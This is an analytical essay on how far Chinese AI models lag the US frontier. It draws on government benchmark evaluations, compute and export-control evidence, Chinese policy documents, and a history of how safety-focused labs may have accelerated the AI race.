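Epoch found that every model at the top of its general index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The shortest lag between Chinese models and the frontier in that period was longer than the average lag for open-weight models, so companies outside China presumably made some of the open-weight models that came closest.

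Estimates of how far a single model lags are rough. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch's table. The first American model with a higher score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But the margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score runs from about 148 to 159. The low end would put it below OpenAI's GPT-5, which was by then more than eight months old, and the high end would put it level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of that error is probably common to all the models, which would make the comparison less uncertain than the range suggests.

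CAISI uses a method from exam design, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It then looks for the date when American models had the same ability as the Chinese model. CAISI gave V4 Pro a score of 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a score of 999 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1260. On this scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

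UK AISI first tested the models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as breaking into a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it. UK AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. One was a company network that takes 32 steps to overrun and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best American model even when it was new.

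The cyber gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and then narrowed. But UK AISI warned against inferring anything from its tests about abilities other than cyber. It also said the tests did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Three months after that jump, Moonshot's new flagship, Kimi K3, had not repeated it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included tests on 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, on an average of 20 weaknesses, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the attack in one of ten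 attempts. UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary, and they based their overall cyber score for the model on one benchmark.

Other tests that July gave a very different impression. scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* that Kimi K3 came third in the world on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

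Estimates continued to disagree in the autumn. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The figure compares scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's best model had 83.4. By late November, the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which gives these scores, estimates that the lag could grow to nine months. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, which may account for some of the 18-point gap.

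### Why the estimates differ

The size of the measured gap depends most on the choice of benchmark. On a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, CAISI found that V4 Pro got 97 percent right and GPT-5.5 got 100. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A test on which every good model gets nearly full marks can't reveal a large gap. LiveBench has this problem to some extent, because five models beat V4.1 Flash by 2.3 points or less. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

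Developers may also train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which raises their scores more than it improves their other abilities. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong by people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results look similar at first. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, but 16 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private.

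This doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained for the test. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 and 41 percent, almost the same as V4 Pro's 74 and 44. PortBench may just be harder, and weaker models from any country may fall further behind on it. Private tests can also exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

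A lag in months also depends on how it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the months since the first closed model that was at least as good. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, the same as GPT-5.4. But the best closed model then scored 60, and GLM's developers could need much longer than 3.4 months to reach that score.

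The measured lag also depends on the date of the test. A Chinese lab's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, and grows whenever an American lab releases a better one. CAISI and UK AISI mostly test Chinese models soon after release, so their figures are closer to the shortest lag than to the average over a year.

All of these estimates use release dates, because outsiders seldom know when a lab finished training a model. Suppose an American lab tests a model for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab tests an equally good one for one month. If the Chinese model comes out four months after the American one, the Chinese lab finished training seven months after the American lab did. Comparisons of released models would have missed the first Claude for months, because Anthropic held it back. Chinese labs can also hold models back, but they have less reason to when they are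 trying to win customers from better-known rivals.

The government tests deserve more weight than the developers' own. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and neither institute has a model to sell. Their figures suggest a lag between releases of six to eight months for general ability and four to seven months for cyber. The true gap in training is probably longer. The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is growing. UK AISI saw it narrow between 2025 and mid-2026, and Epoch's general index shows little change, but the November scores show the American lead growing.

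### How much computing power can China use?

Test scores measure models that labs have already trained. The models a lab can train next depend largely on its computing power, where China is much more than a few months behind.

Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took over three times as many. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about eleven times as many, and xAI's Grok 4 more than eighty times as many, though Epoch marks these last two estimates as speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and 126 for GPT-4, so Moonshot came close to GPT-5 in less than six months with perhaps a tenth of the computation. Followers can often get close to a leader with less computation because methods improve and spread, and because they can train their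 models on the leader's outputs, so Moonshot's result doesn't show that a tenth of the computation would have been enough to reach that level first.

China's own chips won't close the gap soon. Anthropic's *2028* paper cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia's output grows faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the kind of work. The Huawei chip also has half the memory and moves data in and out of it at about a fifth of the speed.

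Huawei's output understates the chips available to Chinese labs, because it leaves out other Chinese chip makers and any American chips that Chinese companies buy under licence, smuggle in or rent abroad. Renting appears to have been important. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after Washington stopped their sale to China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips, but it seemed they could lawfully rent time on them in data centres abroad. Some chips probably went on to China illegally, but companies had less need to smuggle them while renting looked legal.

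In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers chips that are already installed if the data centre later starts serving such a company. BIS now requires a licence for most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

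The US rule's limit on rented chips is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can do about a million billion 16-bit operations a second. If 750 of them ran at 40 percent of that speed, a reasonable guess for a training run, training Kimi K2.5 would take more than seven months and training GPT-5 about seven years, not counting experiments and failed runs. So if the US enforces the rule, Chinese labs won't be able to train a frontier model on chips rented at or below the limit.

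EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out that BIS gave no figure for how much computing power Chinese companies had been renting. Early signs suggest they rented a lot. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that the region now has more computing capacity than it can use. Neither report gives a quantity. The rule can't explain the November test scores, because the labs had trained those models before it existed. It also gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to smuggle chips, since renting was easier and is now closed to them.

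### Copying, matching and leading

Chinese developers could be "close" to the frontier in any of three senses. They might be able to copy a result within months of an American lab achieving it, match the frontier without American models to learn from, or take the lead.

There is very strong evidence that Chinese developers can copy, and every estimate in the table supports this. The copies are useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks that made Anthropic rich. Copies can also be dangerous. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users.

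We know much less about whether Chinese developers could match the frontier independently, because they have always had American models to study. Robert Lea, the analyst behind Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate, credits Chinese progress to growing expertise and to skill at adapting models to domestic chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's hardware, which would make it less dependent on the United States. However, Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is having trouble now that American labs have made their models harder to learn from. We should learn more over the next year, because Chinese labs have lost rented chips and much of their access to American models' outputs at about the same time. If they are still six months behind at the end of 2027, they can probably do a great deal on their own, whereas a gap of eighteen months would mean that much of their earlier speed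 came from following American models.

I can find no good evidence that Chinese developers could take the lead while American labs continue at full speed. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian examines the usual reasons for expecting this, which are China's engineers, electricity and data, and finds them weak. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but a lab can't make much use of it without enough advanced chips and memory. Chinese and American labs get most of their basic training data from the same internet, and only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese.

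Which of these abilities P1 requires depends on who "we" are. If "we" are a single American company, P1 doesn't depend on China at all. If "we" are all the companies in the democracies, P1 requires Chinese developers to be able to match the frontier independently, and soon. Copying wouldn't be enough, because if those companies stopped, there would be nothing new to copy. Chinese developers wouldn't have to be able to overtake a United States moving at full speed.

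Suppose Chinese labs are seven months behind, powerful AI is two years away at the current American pace, and every American lab stops. For seven months the Chinese labs keep their current pace, because they are repeating work the Americans have already done. After that they have to make new advances themselves. At half the American pace, they build powerful AI after about four years and seven months. At a tenth of the pace, they take more than twenty years. In both cases China keeps going, as Amodei predicted, but in the second P1 is false, because nobody builds powerful AI soon.

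A lag of six to eight months therefore gives the leading country little time to use for safety work. A country with an eight-month lead could stop for six months and still be two months ahead, but if its lead were four months, its rival would catch up before the stop ended. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would allow a longer stop. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead how big it would have to be before the United States could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

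But the same lag has lasted for years while Chinese labs had far fewer chips, and they never took the lead, as one would expect of followers. If they are followers, the United States would lose its lead within months of pausing, but China would not then keep advancing at the same speed. The pace of the race would depend largely on how fast the democracies as a group chose to go.

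## Is China trying to reach superintelligence first?

Chinese labs may be able to build powerful AI without American models to study, but P1 also requires that they would try. Amodei assumes this when he writes that authoritarian countries would keep going if the democracies stopped. Several specialists in Chinese technology policy think the government isn't racing for superintelligence, although some Chinese companies may be.

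There are three main hypotheses about what China wants, and each predicts different behaviour. China may be racing, meaning that its leaders want superintelligence and would pursue it whatever the Americans did. It may be following, meaning that they don't much mind who is first but are determined not to fall far behind. Or it may mainly want adoption, the use of AI throughout its economy, and care about the best models only so far as they help with that.

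| | Racing | Following | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official targets | A milestone or date for superintelligence | Keeping up with the best foreign models | Use of AI in factories, schools and offices |
| Computing power | Concentrated in one or two huge training projects | Enough for a few labs to keep up | Spread out to serve users |
| American chips | Buy as many as possible | Buy enough to keep up | Prefer Chinese chips that are good enough |
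| Best models | Kept secret | Open or closed, as competition requires | Cheap or free |
| If American labs stopped | Full speed ahead | Frontier work slows | Frontier work slows, adoption continues |

P1 depends mostly on the bottom row. If China is racing, the race has a cause outside American control, but if China is following, American labs set much of the pace and are partly causing the race themselves. Different hypotheses can also be true of different groups, since a company may be racing while the government that regulates it wants robots in factories.

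### Plans and speeches

China published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that the plan was geared towards using AI in manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders mostly thought of AI during this early push as a set of particular applications, such as computer vision for surveillance, speech recognition and factory automation. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic, puts spending on the government's AI "megaproject" at only $300 million, which went to dozens of small research projects.

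Official language changed after ChatGPT. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party, stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence". The believer in ChinaTalk's debate treats this as a turn towards serious long-term ambitions. But Johanna Costigan explains in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of specialists, that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates as "general-purpose" AI. An official who uses it may only mean a system with many uses, so the appearance of "AGI" in a translation is weak evidence that China is racing.

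In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xinhua, the state news agency, summarized it in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated. In that translation, Xi Jinping said China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "win superiority in the field of AI". Sinocism's *April Politburo study session* translates the phrase as "gain the advantage", which sounds less like a bid for supremacy. Xi wanted China to master advanced chips and build an "autonomously controllable" system of hardware and software. He told officials to "face disparities head-on", which suggests he thought China was behind, and to be "strongly oriented toward applications". He also said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and that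 China needed systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

Four months later, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the policy known as AI Plus, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). Its opening targets are for adoption. Smart devices and AI agents are to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and China is to have an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. Much of the document lists possible uses, including crop breeding, virtual teachers, elder care and municipal paperwork. It also calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and faster engineering of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a lab would need to train frontier models. So the government also wants advanced models, but its deadlines are for using AI.

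The current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, came out in March 2026. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In the translation published by Austria's chamber of commerce, WKO's *15th Five-Year Plan*, the mention ends a sentence in which the planners promise to encourage innovation in agents, robots and swarms "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Costigan notes that the government's work report for 2026, which sets out its plans for the year, didn't mention AGI. She infers that officials regard it as a worthwhile but distant goal for researchers.

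The plan's treatment of computing power is more telling, because it promises "feasibility studies" for ultra-large clusters when American companies were already building gigawatt data centres. A government that expected superintelligence in two years would presumably be past that stage. On self-reliance, the plan calls for an "independent, controllable, and coordinated hardware–software ecosystem", and its next chapter proposes to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

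The plan still takes international competition seriously. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan, and quotes its aim to "win the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". He also finds it strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI plan, which aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

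Xi's longest public statement on the subject is *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), which he gave at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and didn't mention AGI or superintelligence. But he asked how people are to "get along with thinking machines". He wanted laws and warning systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and promised to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

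Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known reference to a loss of control over AI specifically. She isn't sure he means what Western safety researchers mean, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group says she thinks Chinese officials treated the dangers of the models themselves as remote while China's models lagged, and have become more forthcoming as those models approach the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. Xi wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability", and did not propose slowing down.

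### What the companies say and spend

The racing hypothesis fits Chinese companies better than it fits policymakers. Costigan notes that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has publicly said he aspires to create AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further, telling the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI is a stage on the way to artificial superintelligence. Chan, Smith and colleagues conclude in *Full Stack*, a RAND Corporation report on Chinese industrial policy, that some companies, including DeepSeek, are focused on winning a race to AGI but that policymakers are not.

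Chan treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks much less than Silicon Valley about AGI as a turning point in history. He doesn't count Moonshot among the exceptions. The Moonshot work he describes is mostly engineering to get more from scarce computing power, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely and processing long documents with less memory. But a company that wanted to build AGI with too few chips would have to do the same work, so it is weak evidence about Moonshot's aims.

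If Wu is racing to superintelligence, he has a much smaller budget than his American competitors. Chan testified that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. As of April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year, an average of over $160 billion each, which is about nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

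A small budget can reflect a lack of means rather than a lack of desire. American controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and investors have given Chinese start-ups far less money than American ones. A better test would be whether the Chinese government gives something up to get more computing power when it has that choice.

The Trump administration relaxed its export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. Chinese AI companies badly wanted the chips, but Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chip industry. Chan told the columnist Ross Douthat, in *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), that a government sprinting for AGI would have bought as many as it could before Washington changed its mind. He reads the restrictions as a sign that Beijing is making a medium- to long-term bet.

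Beijing's decision to turn down H200 imports is probably the best single piece of evidence against the racing hypothesis, but it has weaknesses. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, and Chinese companies could still rent American chips in Southeast Asia at the time. A patient racer might also accept a slower start to avoid depending on a rival who could cut off supplies at the decisive moment. Chan himself compares China's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. By 2025 Chinese chips had about 41 percent of the domestic market, and a laboratory in Shenzhen had reportedly built a prototype of the extremely precise machine needed to print the most advanced chips, though commercial use was likely years away. All three hypotheses predict such an effort, but Beijing's choice to put it ahead of the models its labs could have trained in the meantime counts against racing.

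The government's incentives also push China's best labs toward slower domestic chips, which a state in a hurry to reach superintelligence would not normally do. In DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan, Charles Sun of Yale writes that the finance ministry proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and that subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese processors. Zhipu adapted its GLM models to Huawei's chips before the plan was final because public contracts in practice required it.

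### Several races, or a slower one

Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world, as well as on model quality. They give many models away, and other developers now download Chinese models from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, more often than American ones. The Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The government has a practical reason to want them, since China's workforce is shrinking and its young people don't want factory jobs.

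Chan attributes this approach partly to policy and partly to necessity. If China runs these other races only because it lacks the chips for the main one, it would join the main one as soon as it had them. When Douthat asked him roughly this, Chan guessed that even with the best American chips Beijing would do more of what it does now. In his view, Chinese leaders think of AI as they thought of the internet, as something to build into schools, hospitals and government offices, and have no "transcendent" view of technology. Arcesati, by contrast, writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Xi's own comparisons support Chan, though Xi chose them for an audience of foreign dignitaries.

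Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, attacks the race argument at a different point. He finds seven questionable assumptions in Anthropic's 2028 paper:

- Transformative AI is about two years away, so the next two years will decide the contest.
- Armies and economies will put it to use almost at once.
- If Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, China will win on adoption.
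- Either the democracies lead or authoritarian governments do, and there is no other outcome.
- If a Chinese lab had built something like Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software weaknesses, the Communist Party would have had it first.
- Chinese labs depend on large-scale distillation of American models.
- A close race makes developers less responsible.

Most of these arguments are about what a Chinese lead would do, and Ding's strongest evidence is about how quickly new technologies are adopted. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. Electricity, for example, changed warfare gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China is especially good at adopting new technology. Its businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, and he argues in a forthcoming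 paper that it lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between industry and the military.

If national power comes from decades of patient use of a technology, a government that concentrates on adoption is competing for that power rather than settling for less. Ding's evidence also suggests that China may not be very good at adoption, the thing its planners most want, which would explain why they keep setting targets for it.

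Ding is least persuasive on recursive self-improvement, as a reader pointed out in a comment. If AI systems can soon do most AI research, the history of electricity may be a poor guide. Ding answers with OpenAI's experiment in building software with no handwritten code, in which the engineers spent every Friday for a while cleaning up "AI slop". This fairly illustrates how much organisations have to adjust, but it comes from a team of three at one stage of a fast-moving technology.

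His fifth objection is also rather weak, as he partly admits. Chinese regulations require some companies to report software weaknesses to the government, and he concedes that these might apply to a lab with a Mythos-like model. He answers that the rules are ambiguous and the ministry may not be able to handle the volume of reports. But ambiguous rules are unlikely to protect a Chinese company from a government that really wants its model.

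### The case that China wants to dominate

The best argument that China is trying to dominate AI accepts nearly everything Chan reports but draws a different conclusion. American Affairs calls Beijing's desire for international leadership in AI "beyond dispute", even though Beijing measures success differently from the Americans, and Chan's own RAND report concludes that China wants to be the global leader by 2030. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* argues that China is positioning itself to dominate through rapid, large-scale adoption. On this reading, the cheap models, the robots and the training programmes that Xi offers to developing countries are all meant to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

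Adoption might also lead to AGI. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* examines how the city exposes AI to real-world problems, and says this supports "China's march to general AI". If general intelligence requires experience of the physical world, a country full of robots and sensors could develop it without building the largest data centre. This version of the racing hypothesis is hard to test, because nearly any sign of adoption would also count as evidence for it.

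There is evidence of military interest, though it is mostly indirect. Chan testified that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defence and attack. The State Council's AI Plus policy includes using AI for "maintaining and shaping national security". The five-year plan promises more research on "active space defense and swarm intelligent control" under the heading "Commercial Aerospace", so officials evidently don't keep civilian and military uses far apart.

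The government also has a lot of power over its AI companies. They must register their models in advance and obey censorship rules, and they remember how regulators cracked down on Chinese internet companies. The Party could therefore adopt Liang's ambition to build AGI very quickly. Chan replies that the labs don't act in complete coordination with Beijing, and that top-down control of technology failed badly in the Mao era. Sun agrees that the state isn't directing companies to build specific models, and says it prefers to shape what is profitable. But this is how the government uses its power now, and it could act differently in an emergency. It could also use that power to stop its labs.

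The evidence that China wants power and influence from AI is strong, but the evidence that it wants to build superintelligence first is much weaker. The two aims support different premises. A government that uses near-frontier models for surveillance and cyberattacks is dangerous, which supports P2 and gives the United States a reason not to fall far behind. Chan supports keeping the current export controls for this kind of reason, and thinks people have overestimated the danger of a Chinese AGI and underestimated the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons. But if China isn't racing to build superintelligence, fear of its army gives American labs little reason to hurry to build it themselves.

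Douthat raised the hawks' reply with Chan. If superintelligence is two to six years away, he suggested, a few months' lead over an authoritarian rival could be very important, whatever that rival now intends. Chan answered that nobody can know the timeline. That doesn't really answer the objection, because uncertainty about the date is a reason to take some precautions. But the hawks' argument has shifted from what China is trying to do to what it might do later.

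### Could Beijing hide a project, or change its mind?

Chan doubts that China has a secret Manhattan Project for AGI, because one would need so many chips and so much electricity that American intelligence would notice. This is convincing if the project aims to overtake American labs despite having worse chips, but less so if it aims only to keep up, because a state laboratory that needed as little computation as Moonshot might look like any other data centre.

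China's public plans are more informative than they may seem, because their main readers are Chinese officials and companies who want to learn what the government will pay for. Zhipu, for example, followed the plans when it moved to Huawei's chips. A plan that hid a race to superintelligence behind targets for smart devices would misdirect a lot of China's money and engineers. Misleading a foreign audience in a speech would do China much less harm. Xi's Shanghai speech was partly a pitch to developing countries, so what he told the Politburo about chips and superiority deserves more weight than what he told the conference about cooperation.

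Plans are less useful for predicting what China would do in new circumstances. Chan says that China's AI industry and policymakers became anxious about falling behind when AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go, and again when ChatGPT came out. The Politburo also first emphasized AGI within months of ChatGPT's release. Such reactions to foreign breakthroughs fit the hypothesis that China is following rather than trying to lead. Enthusiasm for AGI can also fade. AEI reports that some delegates to China's annual political meetings cheered for an AGI "moonshot" one year, but that most thought AGI was a distant goal the next.

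Beliefs about timing may explain most of this. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that the American story of a race is misleading. It reports that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. Officials who believe this will sensibly spend on factories and chips. The same officials might well start to race if they came to believe that an American lab was about to build superintelligence.

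For now, the government's conduct fits a mixture of adoption and following, though a few company founders would race if they could. The next year or two should provide better evidence, now that Chinese labs can rent far fewer American chips abroad. If Beijing still restricts the chips that Washington allows it to import, it is hard to believe it is racing. If it instead lets its labs buy all they can, it is at least afraid of falling behind. Pooling the country's best chips in one or two training clusters would be stronger evidence of racing, because it would take computing power away from the users AI Plus is meant to serve.

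A move away from open models would be harder to interpret. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that the leaders of Chinese labs felt no government pressure to close their models, although the press reported that Beijing was considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones. Arcesati can't tell whether such limits would be meant to improve safety or to stop know-how from leaking abroad. A government racing to reach superintelligence would impose them too, but it would probably also hide its labs' training runs and stop the labs from publishing their methods.

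The most direct test would be for American labs to slow down long enough to see whether Chinese labs also slowed once they had caught up. No American slowdown has lasted that long yet, but Beijing's response to the slowdown proposals and talks of 2026 is some evidence.

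## Have safety-minded labs made the race faster?

If China is mostly following, an American lab that hurries its American rivals also hurries the Chinese ones a few months later. P4 requires this effect to be small. It is the term a in the inequality for entry, the risk a new lab adds by speeding everyone up. Nobody has measured it, but there is evidence about how it could happen. A lab can provoke somebody into founding a rival, publish research that others use, release products that others have to respond to, draw new money into the field, or give Chinese developers a better model to copy.

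### A chain of founders

DeepMind started in London in 2010. Shane Legg, one of its founders, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, worried about the dangers of AI. Google bought the company in January 2014, and Altman wrote his email about "someone other than Google" sixteen months later. In 2021, a group led by Amodei started Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, that they no longer trusted Altman and felt they had to leave quickly. Scaling laws implied that a frontier model would cost more every year, so founders who waited would find it harder to catch up. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023.

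The founders' motives are well documented. OpenAI might well not exist if its founders had trusted DeepMind, and Anthropic might well not exist if its founders had trusted OpenAI. But a new lab speeds others up only if they respond to it. If Google had already been going as fast as it could in 2015, the founding of OpenAI would not have sped it up.

### What GPT-3 and ChatGPT changed

Google was not going as fast as it could. The best evidence for this comes from 2019 to 2022, after the future founders of Anthropic took charge of much of OpenAI's research. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that members of its founding team had developed scaling laws in 2019 and then led the effort to train GPT-3, "arguably the first modern 'large' language model".

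According to Hao, Microsoft was about to give OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once. At the time, a model trained on a few dozen chips counted as large. Some colleagues argued for scaling up more gradually, but Amodei got his way. He planned to build the model as fast as possible and then delay its release, so that OpenAI would have time to make it safe. This was an early version of the buffer he later recommended for the United States. The plan didn't work very well, because OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

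Hao describes how others reacted to GPT-3, which persuaded many researchers. DeepMind put more resources into language models. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders declined. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources and didn't get them. Chinese companies added large models to their other projects without reorganising around them. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, persuaded the people who controlled the money. Google declared a "code red" and merged its two AI laboratories, Meta committed itself fully, and Chinese investors began to pay for very large models.

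This seems to conflict with the claim that somebody else would have done the same thing at about the same time. Others may have come up with the ideas without OpenAI. In 2017, researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published similar regularities in how models improve with scale. But Baidu didn't then spend a fortune on the biggest language model it could build, and neither did Google, which had invented the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 is based. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a vague goal. Some critics guess that a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later without OpenAI. Google did have an unreleased chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021, but that was a year after GPT-3, so it doesn't show what Google would have done without OpenAI.

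Safety research contributed as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they prefer. Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published an influential version in 2017, partly as a step towards making AI do what people want. In their experiments, people had to judge less than one percent of a system's behaviour, which made the method practical. In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI also relied on RLHF to build ChatGPT.

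Anthropic has defended RLHF as real safety research. RLHF made later work such as Constitutional AI possible, and Anthropic hoped that other developers would invest in safety methods if they saw that these methods make models more valuable. This is plausible, but a method that makes a model more valuable also gives developers a reason to build more models. The same technique can raise a model's value and lower everyone's chance of disaster, and the argument over RLHF is about which effect is larger.

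### Money and chips

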